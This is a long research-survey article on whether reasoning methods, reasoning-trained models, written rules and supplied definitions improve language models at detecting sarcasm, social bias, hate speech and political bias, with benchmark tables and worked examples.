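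Tree search did badly on simple tasks because it introduced irrelevant considerations. A direct answer correctly classified a story about a Michigan wine-sales dispute as business news, while graph search moved it to world news. Reasoning could, however, help detect irony that a direct answer had missed. One model interpreted "Dry your eyes mate, they're only trousers" literally until it reasoned about it. These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it applies.

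Long chain of thought was the best method on average for irony and sarcasm, but its effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2 gained between 6.7 and 12.5 points, GPT-5.2 gained 1.9 and 4.4, and the other two models lost up to 3.5.

Gemini may have had little to gain because it was already reasoning. Its "direct" answers on the sarcasm test used about 550 tokens per tweet, far more than a short tweet and a one-word label need. DeepSeek used about 60. Without Gemini, the average gain from ordinary chain of thought is still small, rising from half a point to one point.

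### When a large gain repairs a bad start

The small models' scores changed much more. On sarcasm, tree search raised Qwen3-8B's macro-F1 from 32.0 to 67.7, while chain of thought lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 62.1 to 52.2. Taken at face value, these results show reasoning greatly helping one model and considerably hurting another of the same size.

Qwen's starting point was very low, though. *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024) reports a test set of 200 sarcastic tweets and 1,200 others. A program that never reported sarcasm would score 46.2 on this measure, much higher than Qwen's direct answers.

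Guo and colleagues report accuracy and macro-F1 but not the two error rates. With the size of each class known, however, those two scores are enough to estimate the rates, assuming that nearly every answer was a valid label:

| Model and method | Macro-F1 | Sarcastic tweets found | Other tweets wrongly flagged | Average share correct over both classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, direct | 32.0 | nearly all | 79% | 60% |
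| Qwen3-8B, tree search | 67.7 | 63% | 17% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, direct | 62.1 | 48% | 18% | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chain of thought | 52.2 | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| Never reports sarcasm | 46.2 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

When Qwen answered directly, it labelled almost every tweet sarcastic. Tree search cut its false alarm rate from 79% to 17%, but also made it miss more than a third of the sarcastic tweets. Llama changed in the opposite direction. It missed half of the sarcastic tweets when it answered directly. With chain of thought, it found nearly all of them but also flagged half of the ordinary tweets.

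If the two classes count equally, both models improved and reached about the same level. Llama's macro-F1 fell because ordinary tweets outnumber sarcastic ones by six to one, so the extra false alarms far outnumbered the extra correct flags. The 36-point gain and the 10-point loss therefore reflect each model's starting point and the measure used more than how well each model reasons.

A low initial score can also be improved with less computation. Four labelled examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-8B's direct score on irony from 44.0 to 60.7. With both the examples and ordinary chain of thought, the model scored 78.2, almost the same as tree search without examples (78.7). The examples helped less on sarcasm. The direct score rose only to 42.3, still below the score of a program that never reports sarcasm, while examples and chain of thought together reached 63.1.

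Reasoning step by step can help even a model that already scores well. GPT-5.2 had the highest direct score on sarcasm, 75.0, and long chain of thought raised it to 79.4. But the large models that gained the most, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, had the two lowest starting scores in that group. Tian and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Mixtral-8x22B gained the most in their study, and when it answered before reasoning, it had labelled most pairs "does not reinforce stereotypes" whatever they contained.

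### Reconciling the results

Tian and colleagues found that larger models tended to gain more from reasoning, while Chochlakis and colleagues found that they gained less. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the reasoning came from different sources. In Tian and colleagues' stereotype study, each model generated its own analysis, and a larger model has probably learned more stereotypes to draw on. In Chochlakis and colleagues' study of emotion and morality, the model had to follow someone else's way of distinguishing, for example, anger from sadness, which is harder for a model with strong priors.

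The studies also had different baselines. Many of the models in the stereotype study were not far above chance when they answered before reasoning, and they had no labelled examples. Chochlakis and colleagues compared reasoning with prompts that contained up to 45 labelled examples, which left fewer errors for reasoning to correct.

This suggests that step-by-step reasoning should help bias detection most when the text implies a stereotype that the model has learned about but misses in a quick answer, and least when the difficulty is a dataset's own convention, such as whether a flattering generalisation counts as bias. Labelled examples can teach such a convention, as they seem to have done in Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, but it is not obvious how a model could work one out by reasoning about the text alone.

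The effect of reasoning also varies between models on the same task. With the same tweets and instructions, long chain of thought raised Kimi-K2's sarcasm score by 12.5 points but lowered Qwen3-Max's by 0.8, even though Kimi-K2 started only about five points lower. Nobody has yet shown how to predict which models will benefit, so developers have to test reasoning on the model and kind of text they plan to use.

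## Models trained to reason before they answer

Developers can train a model to reason, rather than prompt it to, by rewarding it for correct answers. A program can check those answers in mathematics and coding, but the reference label for bias is often less certain. In tests on social judgements, reasoning models did better at some fine distinctions but gained little on simple ones. Longer thinking did not steadily reduce their errors.

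### Learning from checkable answers

The usual method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts with a question that has a known answer. The model writes several reasoning traces, each ending in an answer. A program gives a trace 1 point if its answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the successful traces more likely. Nobody grades the reasoning, so if a model learns to check its work, it does so because traces that include a check reach the right answer more often.

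*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) notes that the method has worked well in fields with clear right answers, where a rule-based checker can replace a learned model of human preferences. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the first algorithm of this type, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It scores each trace against the others for the same question:

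advantage = (reward of the trace − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model writes 16 reasoning traces about a joke. Twelve conclude that the joke is biased and four that it isn't. If the gold label is "biased", each of the twelve gets an advantage of about +0.6 and each of the four about −1.7, so training makes the twelve more likely and the four less likely. If all 16 traces agree, every advantage is zero and the joke has no effect on training.

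### Why a disputed label is a weaker reward

If the gold label for the joke is wrong, the four traces that missed the stereotype get about +1.7 each, and the twelve that recognised it get −0.6.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives when a model can still learn despite such errors. *J* is the share of right answers that earn the reward minus the share of wrong answers that earn it. In this theory, the model improves if *J* is above zero, makes no progress at zero and gets worse below zero. Experiments on programming tasks reproduced this boundary. If there are two possible labels and a share η of the labels assigned is wrong, *J* = (1 − η) − η = 1 − 2η. Wrong labels shrink the measured gaps between models by the same factor. At η = 0.10, *J* is 0.80. For sentences that 60% of people would call biased, the majority vote of a three-person panel matches the wider majority's view about 65% of the time,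 so *J* is only about 0.30.

Even a correct label is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct mathematical answer, which a faulty derivation rarely produces. With only two labels to choose from, a model can easily label a joke correctly on the basis of a faulty argument, and the reward then reinforces that argument.

The disputed texts may also be the ones that the model learns most from. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compares how 13 models, three PhD students and 165 crowd workers labeled texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed with each other most on texts that also divided the students. GRPO learns only from texts on which one model's traces disagree. The study compared different models, not repeated traces from one, but if these are largely the same texts, much of the training signal comes from the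 least reliable labels. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement, so a better definition of bias could make the reward more reliable.

How much this harms training is uncertain. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that replacing up to 30% of the right answers with the model's own most common wrong answer left performance close to that of training on clean data in most settings. Zhu and Kang found that mathematical accuracy fell by 1.5% with 10% wrong answers and by 9.8% when all were wrong. Both results suggest that a moderate share of errors is tolerable.

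Human mistakes reduced accuracy more in Zhu and Kang's second test, where models had to translate questions into database queries. The researchers checked 600 training examples and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the uncorrected set were 5% to 12% less accurate. Some of the errors came from ambiguous wording, so this test is the closer parallel to bias labeling. But experts can usually agree on how to correct a database query, whereas they may not agree on how to label a disputed joke.

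### The same model with thinking on and off

Some models have a thinking mode that users can switch off, so researchers can test the effect of reasoning without changing the model. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) tested seven of these models: four sizes of Qwen3, two of Granite 3.3, and Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB), sorted product reviews into five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive (Amazon), and chose one of 27 emotions for social media posts (GoEmotions). Huang and Wang tried prompts with no labelled examples and prompts with 5 to 50. The table compares the two modes with no examples and with each mode's best-performing number of examples. Changes are in F1 points out of 100.

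| Task and prompt | Average change from thinking | Range | Models that improved | Median slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, no examples | +0.5 | −0.9 to +2.1 | 5 of 7 | 3.9 times |
| Film reviews, best prompt | −0.3 | −2.2 to +0.5 | 4 of 7 | 4.3 times |
| Product reviews, no examples | +0.5 | −10.2 to +12.2 | 3 of 7 | 4.4 times |
| Product reviews, best prompt | −3.0 | −10.2 to +0.5 | 3 of 7 | 6.1 times |
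| Emotions, no examples | +4.3 | −6.1 to +16.0 | 6 of 7 | 6.5 times |
| Emotions, best prompt | +3.4 | −3.6 to +8.8 | 6 of 7 | 8.3 times |

Thinking helped in 12 of the 14 comparisons on emotions. Both exceptions involved the 2-billion-parameter Granite, the smallest model. Each model appears twice, so this is weaker evidence than 14 separate models. On film reviews there was almost no room to improve, because every model already scored about 95 or higher without thinking. On product reviews the effect varied a lot between models, and labelled examples removed most of the benefit. Magistral gained 12.2 points from thinking without examples but lost 0.9 with them.

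Among the Qwen3 models, thinking helped the larger ones more on emotions. Without examples, it added 1.1 points at 4 billion parameters, 2.6 at 8 billion, 6.5 at 14 billion and 6.9 at 32 billion. When the models answered directly, they scored between 34.7 and 37.5, with no consistent relation to size, so size helped on this task only when the models reasoned. These results cover one model family on one dataset, but Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern with Vicuna on stereotypes.

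The largest gain was Magistral's 16 points on emotions, but part of this made up for a direct score of 22.0, the lowest of the seven. Examples alone raised the score to 35.0. Examples and thinking together raised it to 43.7, but Magistral took 54 times as long per post as it did without thinking.

Huang and Wang's most striking result is that DeepSeek-R1 scored 19.9 points lower than DeepSeek-V3 on film reviews when the prompt contained no examples. The two models share a base but had different training afterwards, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of switching thinking on. With examples in the prompt, both scored 99.3, so R1 was able to judge the reviews. Its poor score without examples may have more to do with how it interpreted the task or formatted its answer.

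The study's explanation is that thinking helps more as the number of classes grows. In plainly positive reviews, thinking models sometimes focused on a small complaint, such as a weak subplot, and occasionally changed their classification because of it. Distinguishing disappointment from sadness, however, requires weighing small cues. But the three datasets also differ in subject and style, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

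It is therefore unclear whether thinking helps models detect bias. Labelling text as biased or not involves only two classes, like the film reviews, but an implied stereotype can depend on cues as subtle as those that separate two emotions. Thinking doesn't always help with complex tasks, either. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), which tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, found that slow thinking hurt performance on the most complex questions and that extra effort made no significant difference on two simpler benchmarks.

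### Reasoning models as expert annotators

An older comparison, *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), found that reasoning models were rarely significantly better at labelling specialist text. It used 200 items from each of five datasets in finance, law and biomedicine. Tasks included deciding whether a statement about monetary policy favoured higher or lower interest rates and identifying the purpose of a passage in a court decision. Experts supplied the gold labels, and the prompts included the experts' guidelines.

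The researchers compared two reasoning models, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, against the best of four ordinary models on each dataset. The ordinary models either answered directly or wrote a chain of thought first. Only two of the 20 comparisons were statistically significant, and in both, Claude beat the best chain-of-thought result.

The reasoning models may be more accurate even where the differences were not significant. Averaged over the five datasets, the best direct answers were 70.4% accurate, compared with 72.0% for o3-mini and 72.9% for Claude. With only 200 items per dataset, a lead of 5.5 points was not significant and a lead of 6 points was, so the study could easily have missed a real gain of two or three points. The comparison also favored the direct answers, because they came from whichever of four models had done best on the same items. However, two significant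 results out of 20 are not much more than the one expected by chance, and the models differed in far more than reasoning.

In a further experiment, three models discussed the items they disagreed on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first label, even when another model had the right label and gave a valid reason for it. Tseng and colleagues suggest overconfidence as one explanation. A team that uses a reasoning model to settle disputes between detectors might therefore get a firm answer that is no more accurate.

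Both reasoning models date from early 2025, and current models are far stronger, so the study's results are a poor guide to how a 2026 model would score. The study is still a useful warning that success at mathematics does not necessarily carry over to labelling.

### BiasGuard: rules, reasoning and training

BiasGuard is a 14-billion-parameter detector trained specifically to reason about social bias. Fan, Chen and Liu (2025) argue in *BiasGuard* that ordinary classifiers miss a writer's intentions, while general-purpose models lack clear criteria and flag too much as biased. They address both problems by combining written rules with two stages of training.

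The rules take the model through a fixed sequence:

1. Identify any group in the text and the behaviour or trait that the text links to it.
2. Compare that link with definitions of bias drawn from sociology.
3. Work out what the sentence is doing. It may assert a stereotype, report someone else's view, deny it, or imply it through sarcasm or a rhetorical question.
4. Apply seven standards, which cover matters such as overgeneralisation, loaded language and missing evidence. The last warns against flagging a text that mentions a prejudice in order to criticise it.
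5. Give a verdict and a confidence score.

Under these rules, a sentence that calls all Muslims terrorists is biased, but one about Africans trafficking other Africans in Libya is not, because it makes a limited factual claim.

In the first training stage, a larger "teacher" model, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, applied the rules to each training text and wrote several reasoning traces. The researchers then trained the smaller model to reproduce traces whose verdicts matched the gold labels. The smaller model was also a version of R1, so it could already reason at length.

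In the second stage, the smaller model wrote eight traces of its own for each text. The researchers paired traces that reached the right label with traces that didn't, and used direct preference optimization, which minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))]).

Here *w* is the trace with the right label and *l* is the one with the wrong label. π is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a trace, and π₀ is the probability that the first-stage model assigned to it. The function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls the penalty for moving away from the first-stage model. The loss falls as *w* becomes more likely relative to *l*. As in GRPO, training judges a trace only by whether its label is right, and Fan, Chen and Liu acknowledge that nothing verifies the reasoning.

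The researchers trained the detector on texts from RedditBias and ToxiGen, then tested it on held-out texts from both and on three other datasets. They compared it with five classifiers and moderation tools, and with three general models, each tested with and without the rules in the prompt. "Over-fairness" is their term for wrongly flagging harmless text, apparently counted as a share of all texts. All figures are percentages, and the averages give each dataset equal weight.

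| Model | ToxiGen | RedditBias | Implicit Toxicity | SBIC | Gab Hate Corpus | Average accuracy | Average over-fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 60 | 31 | 57 | 55 | 51 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with rules | 63 | 71 | 71 | 88 | 68 | 72 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 67 | 54 | 54 | 58 | 62 | 59 | 18 |
| GPT-4o with rules | 68 | 75 | 75 | 81 | 71 | 74 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 70 | 47 | 45 | 52 | 47 | 52 | 29 |
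| DeepSeek-R1 32B with rules | 71 | 72 | 62 | 94 | 68 | 73 | 9 |
| BiasGuard 14B | 73 | 79 | 81 | 74 | 71 | 76 | 9 |

BiasGuard was the most accurate detector on three of the five datasets. On ToxiGen, a classifier trained for that dataset reached 90%. On Implicit Toxicity, BiasGuard scored 81%, at most 7 points more than a program that flagged every text would score. One moderation tool flagged almost nothing in that dataset and was wrong on 74% of the texts, so at least that share is biased.

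Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from the written rules, which raised average accuracy by 15 points for GPT-4o, 22 for Llama and 21 for R1, and cut over-fairness by half or more. The rules also set out steps of analysis, so prompted reasoning could explain some of the gain. Training in reasoning seems to have added little. R1 was only about a point more accurate than Llama on average, with or without the rules, despite being four times larger.

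Training on the task added another 2.5 points over the teacher with the same rules. That is respectable for a model less than half the teacher's size, but the gain was uneven. BiasGuard beat its teacher by 2 and 8 points on the two datasets that supplied its training texts. On the other three, it beat the teacher by 19 and 3 points but trailed by 20 on SBIC, where it wrongly flagged 13% of the texts and the teacher wrongly flagged none. Training may have taught BiasGuard to draw the line between biased and harmless text differently from SBIC's annotators.

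Fan, Chen and Liu also compared versions of their model and found that rules in the prompt, the first stage and the second stage each improved accuracy. Their comparison did not include the same 14B model trained on the same texts with labels alone, so the gain from the two stages could come from better reasoning or simply from seeing labelled examples. Majumdar and colleagues' RoBERTa learned a great deal from labels without writing any reasoning.

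Other trained moderation models have the same problem. *CARO* (2026) describes a model trained to reason by analogy. The model reached an F1 of 81.2% on biased language and beat general reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, but unlike them, it had been trained on moderation data. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that in detecting hateful memes, supervised training on worked examples reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 at best, while reinforcement learning alone reached 0.75.

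Written rules do not always help as much as they did here. *To Jev or Not?* gave seven small or specialised detectors each dataset's own definition of hate speech. Adding the definition significantly improved performance in eight of 28 comparisons and significantly worsened it in eight, while the other 12 were inconclusive. BiasGuard's comparison models may have gained more because they flagged so much harmless text without the rules, which explicitly discourage this.

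### More effort on 2026 models

No published test seems to vary a 2026 model's reasoning effort on hate speech, sexism or stereotypes while keeping everything else fixed. *To Jev or Not?* tested GPT-6 Sol on four hate-speech datasets but didn't compare effort levels.

The nearest evidence on hate speech is older and comes from Ni and colleagues' experiment on annotator disagreement. When they forced reasoning models to extend their thinking, F1 on the majority label rose in 47.5% of 40 comparisons across all their tasks after one extension and in 50% after two, which is about what chance would give.

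In newer tests on related judgements, the gains from more reasoning effort mostly level off or reverse. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (2026) had models predict whether prosecutors would charge a suspect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's macro-F1 rose from 0.832 at low effort to 0.852 at medium. On a second task, identifying which type of decision not to prosecute applied, its score rose from 0.785 to 0.807 and then slipped to 0.803 at high effort, a drop too small to mean much. GPT-5.4's score on the first task fell from 0.728 at low effort to 0.714 at medium, and its performance collapsed at the extra-high setting.

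*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested intuitive judgements about images and videos. On questions about social roles and norms, one model's score rose from 31 to 46 at the second reasoning effort level, then stayed between 42 and 47. Two other models scored lower at their highest level than at their lowest (41 versus 46, and 37 versus 39). Extra reasoning may work particularly badly for moderation with set rules. *GMP* (2026) found that switching off chain-of-thought made models faster and more accurate at this task, possibly because open-ended reasoning departed from the literal instructions.

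An average score can stay flat while many individual answers change. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) tested eight models on multi-step computer tasks. When GPT-5.6 Sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before. With one run per setting, some of those changes must be due to chance. But *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra reasoning that only wastes time from the kind that turns a right answer into a wrong one. In a bias detector, the second kind would mean that raising the effort clears some wrongly flagged posts but flags other harmless ones.

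The effort setting isn't a reliable measure of how much a model reasons. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Claude Opus 5 could decide when to think, and at maximum effort it did so on only 21.8% of attempts at a set of forced choices. If results don't change across effort levels, reasoning may not help, or the model may have done little extra reasoning. To distinguish these explanations, a test of bias detection would have to record how much the model wrote at each level.

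One way to limit the cost of reasoning is to reserve it for difficult texts. *When in Doubt, Consult* (2025) describes a sexism detector in which a fast classifier labels the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a language model that reasons from several points of view. The detector achieved the best published results on almost all tasks in two sexism benchmarks, but its classifier also had specialised training, so the results can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

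## Judgements that depend on context beyond the sentence

Whether some posts are hateful depends on who wrote them, who the audience was and which rules the platform applies, as well as on the wording. For example, a friendly message containing the n-word can express solidarity if the writer is Black and be an insult if the writer isn't. Longer reasoning helps only if the model can work out these facts from the text or from what it learned in training.

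### Who is speaking, and to whom

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, showed 21 people posts containing a slur against their own community and asked whether a moderation model should report each post as hate speech. The annotators answered twice for each post, once assuming the author belonged to the community and once assuming the author was an outsider. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs: the n-word, the f-word (against gay people) and the b-word (against women).

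The researchers compared the answers with scores from Perspective API, a widely used Google tool that gives each text a single score. For the n-word, the gap between that score and the share of annotators who would report the post averaged 0.42 for a Black author and 0.14 for an outsider. Perspective's score is the same in both cases, so the annotators' own answers must have changed by at least 28 percentage points on average. (Only six people judged these posts, so the figure is rough.)

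A detector that sees only the wording has to treat a post the same way whether a member of the group or an outsider wrote it. Suppose 100 posts have identical wording, and 70 are harmless posts from members while 30 are hateful posts from outsiders. The detector does best by leaving all 100 alone, which is the right decision for 70 of them. A chain of thought doesn't raise this limit, because the model generates it from the same wording and it adds no information about the author. If user profiles let the detector distinguish members from outsiders 90% of the time, the limit rises to 90.

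*AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a detector of reclaimed slurs that learns from a language model's estimates of how likely a tweet's author is to belong to the LGBTQ+ community. The model bases these estimates on the tweet and the user's bio, so a gay user whose tweet and bio give no hint of their sexuality would still seem to be outside the community.

Other missing facts are general knowledge. One post in Chance and colleagues' collection paraphrases a song by the rapper Noname, and another uses the f-word in its British sense of "cigarette". Perspective gave both much higher scores than the annotators' answers justified. A large language model may well have learned the song and the slang, so greater size could help here, though it can't when the author is unknown.

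Even knowing which group a post's author belongs to doesn't settle every case. When the annotators all assumed the author was a member of the group, their agreement (α) on whether to report a post was still only 0.17 to 0.20.

Giving a model more of the conversation can also fail to help. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1.25 million news comments and found that it often mistakes the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Replies deep in a thread say "you" more often, so Haiku's labels make threads look more toxic as they go on, while the crowd's labels show a slight decline. When Haiku also saw the comment each reply was answering, this error grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of the thread.

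The crowd produced the gold labels without seeing the comment before each one, but this missing context does not seem to explain Haiku's poor result. On a smaller set where people did see the earlier comment, their labels showed a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies. For every model that Yue and Vance tested, the link became weaker.

### What the platform's rule covers

Rules differ between communities as well as between platforms. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities. A model sees a comment with its surrounding context and must choose which of the community's rules the comment breaks, if any. According to *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 on this test with high reasoning effort and the fullest context. A program that always answered "no rules broken"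 would score 50.0.

Part of the difficulty is that moderators often apply criteria that can't be inferred from the written rules, as *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) found for the more specific rules. Past decisions can show what those criteria are. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* gave similar past cases to Jev, a commercial model that selects from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. When the prompt already contained all the rules, adding these cases raised the share of violations that Jev handled correctly from 37.1% to 62.3%. Reasoning for longer about the rules alone would not have given a model this information.

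### Supplying the definition of hate speech

A dataset's definition of hate speech is another fact that a model can lack, and it is easy to supply. *To Jev or Not?* tested the effect in October 2026 on four datasets whose definitions differ:

- **Dynamic** contains texts that people wrote to fool classifiers. Its definition excludes attacks on people for being male, white or heterosexual.
- **Measuring Hate Speech (MHS)** contains comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter. It covers hostility towards anyone because of an innate characteristic.
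- **HateXplain** contains posts from Twitter and Gab. Its creators never published their annotation instructions, so the researchers used the definition from an older dataset with the same classes.
- **HateCheck** contains short, constructed test cases. It covers abuse based on a list of protected characteristics.

"Men are trash" is therefore hateful under the MHS definition but not under Dynamic's. A model can't determine which definition applies unless the prompt states it or gives other information that identifies it.

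The researchers ran six set-ups of decision models, which like Jev select from fixed answers, and CoPE, a moderation model trained to follow whatever policy it receives. Each model classified the same texts with and without the definition. Among the decision models, the definition changed between 2.8% and 28% of predictions. Many of these changes cancelled out, and the 28 comparisons produced as many significant losses in macro-F1 as gains (eight of each). These are some of the results:

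| Model and dataset | Predictions changed | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, HateXplain | 20.4% | 16.1% | 4.3% | +10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Dynamic | 20.9% | 7.1% | 13.8% | −7.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Dynamic | 19.1% | 7.9% | 11.2% | +0.7 |
| CoPE, HateCheck | 3.4% | 0.8% | 2.5% | −2.1 |
| Jev, HateCheck | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | +0.1 |

The same 4-billion-parameter model changed about a fifth of its answers on two datasets, mostly for the better on one and mostly for the worse on the other. CoPE's macro-F1 fell on all four datasets, even though it was trained to follow a supplied policy.

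This comparison didn't include the large commercial models, which may make better use of a definition. The models also received descriptions of the labels along with the definition, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Some definitions also leave out things that annotators considered. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) points out that only some definitions acknowledge that hate can be implicit. A model that follows one of the other definitions literally might not flag an insinuation.

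In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) studied the reasons that models give. They asked eight older systems, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, whether each slur in the 300 posts was reclaimed or derogatory. When the prompt defined the two terms, the models' explanations contained many words from the definitions, such as "camaraderie" and "pride". Vocabulary about reclaiming slurs appeared even in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. The definitions raised F1 for four systems and lowered it for two, and the other two couldn't be given one.

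The models agreed poorly with the community's majority labels, with κ between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs and mostly below zero for the n-word. The n-word scores are weak evidence about the models, though, because the annotators themselves agreed no better than chance on whether the word was reclaimed (α = −0.03).

### Splitting the decision into questions

If a model misreads a long definition, shorter questions might help. For three of the four datasets, *To Jev or Not?* used two:

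1. **Targeting:** does the text target people because of the group they belong to?
2. **Abuse:** does it express abuse or hostility towards them?

A fixed rule then labels the text as hate only if both answers are "yes". Take the invented post "Immigrants are parasites":

| Post | Targeting | Abuse | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Immigrants are parasites", both answers right | yes | yes | hate |
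| "Immigrants are parasites", first answer wrong | no | yes | not hate |
| "You are a parasite", both answers right | no | yes | not hate |
| "You are a parasite", first answer wrong | yes | yes | hate |

Suppose a model labels a post hateful only if it decides that the post is abusive and that it targets a group. One wrong answer can change the label in either direction. If the model gets each question right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will answer both correctly for only 81% of hateful posts and miss the other 19%. It will wrongly label as hateful 9% of posts that are abusive but don't target a group, and 1% of posts that are neither abusive nor aimed at a group. Splitting the decision into two questions therefore tends to reduce false alarms but miss more hate.

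The smaller models often behaved this way. Qwen3.5-2B labelled almost every MHS comment as hate when it answered directly. Asking it the two questions corrected 1,255 of its false alarms, and in 96% of those cases the model recognised abuse but answered that the abuse wasn't about identity. Decider, another small model, erred in the same direction, and the share of hateful texts it found on HateCheck fell from 76% to 17%.

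On Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain together, splitting the decision significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, it lowered macro-F1 in 3 of 10 comparisons and improved it in none. This experiment included two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, and neither improved significantly on any dataset. Luna lost 6.4 points on MHS and Sol lost 5.7 on HateXplain. Unlike the small models, they found more of the hateful posts but also flagged more harmless ones. They must have answered "yes" to both questions about many posts they had judged harmless as a whole.

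Both commercial models ran with reasoning switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how well a reasoning model would answer the questions. In the BiasGuard study, rules that set out steps of analysis did help, though its models had done badly without them.

The datasets have no human labels for the separate questions, so nobody can check which answers were wrong. A related test suggests that the models find it much harder to judge the abuse in a text than to recognise which group the text mentions. Every decision model could identify the group a HateCheck text referred to, with a macro-F1 above 0.92. None scored above 0.70 on whether the abuse was aimed at the whole group or at one person, or above 0.54 on what kind of abuse a Dynamic text contained.

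### Hateful or merely offensive

HateXplain has three classes: hate speech, offensive and normal. The middle one is for posts that are crude or insulting without attacking a group. *To Jev or Not?* compared models on 1,000 posts:

| Model | Macro-F1 | F1, hate | F1, offensive | F1, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier, trained | 0.639 | 0.737 | 0.473 | 0.706 |
| DistilBERT, trained | 0.629 | 0.722 | 0.448 | 0.717 |
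| GPT-6 Sol, untrained on the task | 0.604 | 0.694 | 0.448 | 0.671 |

The simple classifier in the first row counts words and short strings of letters, gives each a weight learned from 5,000 labelled posts, and adds up the weights. It can't follow an argument or recognise a quotation, but it scored higher than one of the strongest models of 2026.

The word-count classifier probably outscored GPT-6 Sol because it learned which words HateXplain's annotators treated as hateful and which as merely rude, not because it understood the posts better. Sol had only a substitute definition to work from, and it labelled 42% of the offensive posts as hate. With 1,000 posts, some of the 3.5-point gap could also be chance. All three models did worst on the offensive class, so the annotators may not have separated offensive posts from hateful ones consistently.

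### Labels that break their own definition

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) checks whether a classifier trained on a dataset learns the dataset's definition. The researchers break the definition into parts, such as which groups can be targets and whether stereotypes count, and test the classifier on simple sentences for each part. If it fails on a part that the definition clearly covers, they search the training data for the cause.

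The method revealed gaps in all six datasets it was applied to, including Dynamic, MHS and HateXplain. The classifier trained on Dynamic flagged attacks on white people, which the definition excludes. Of the 1,140 training texts containing the word "white", 746 were labelled "hate", many because they claimed white superiority. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the word with hate.

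Some labels in MHS contradict each other. One comment calling men "trash" is labelled "hate", while two others that say the same thing are not. No detector can match all three labels by applying one rule, however well it reasons. A keyword search can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. They may explain some of the losses in *To Jev or Not?*, since a model that follows the definition more closely will disagree with labels that don't follow it.

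### Political bias in news

News posts combine several of these problems, because a short post may quote someone and leave out the story around it. *Bridging Human and Model Perspectives* (Banik, Rahman and colleagues, November 2025) compared people and models on headlines and Facebook posts about the first months of the war between Israel and Hamas. Three researchers sorted about 15,000 posts into seven classes, such as "unbiased", "biased against Palestine", "biased against Israel" and "unclear". They agreed well for such a task (κ of 0.65 to 0.68).

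Zero-shot GPT-5 matched the human label on 55.3% of 2,961 posts (κ = 0.34). A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 77.2% on a separate test set. GPT-5 often answered "unbiased" when a post was ambiguous or belonged to a rare class.

Banik and colleagues also gave GPT-5 the annotation guidelines, with and without labelled examples. Accuracy fell from 68% with neither to 63% with the guidelines alone and 58% with both, which they take as a sign that instructions made the model too cautious. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-5 labelled a different number of posts in each condition (877, 656 and 714), and most of those posts were "unbiased" or "unclear". κ was 0.09, 0.08 and 0.07, so agreement was barely better than chance in all three conditions and hardly differed between them.

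The paper's main conclusion is that models detect sentiment towards named actors and not political bias itself. It rests on a reading of the errors, with examples that come mostly from RoBERTa:

- RoBERTa labelled "There are terrorists in my house" as biased against Palestine, apparently because of one word.
- It treated a headline that quoted Benjamin Netanyahu as the outlet's own opinion.
- When a post criticised both sides, it often chose only one.

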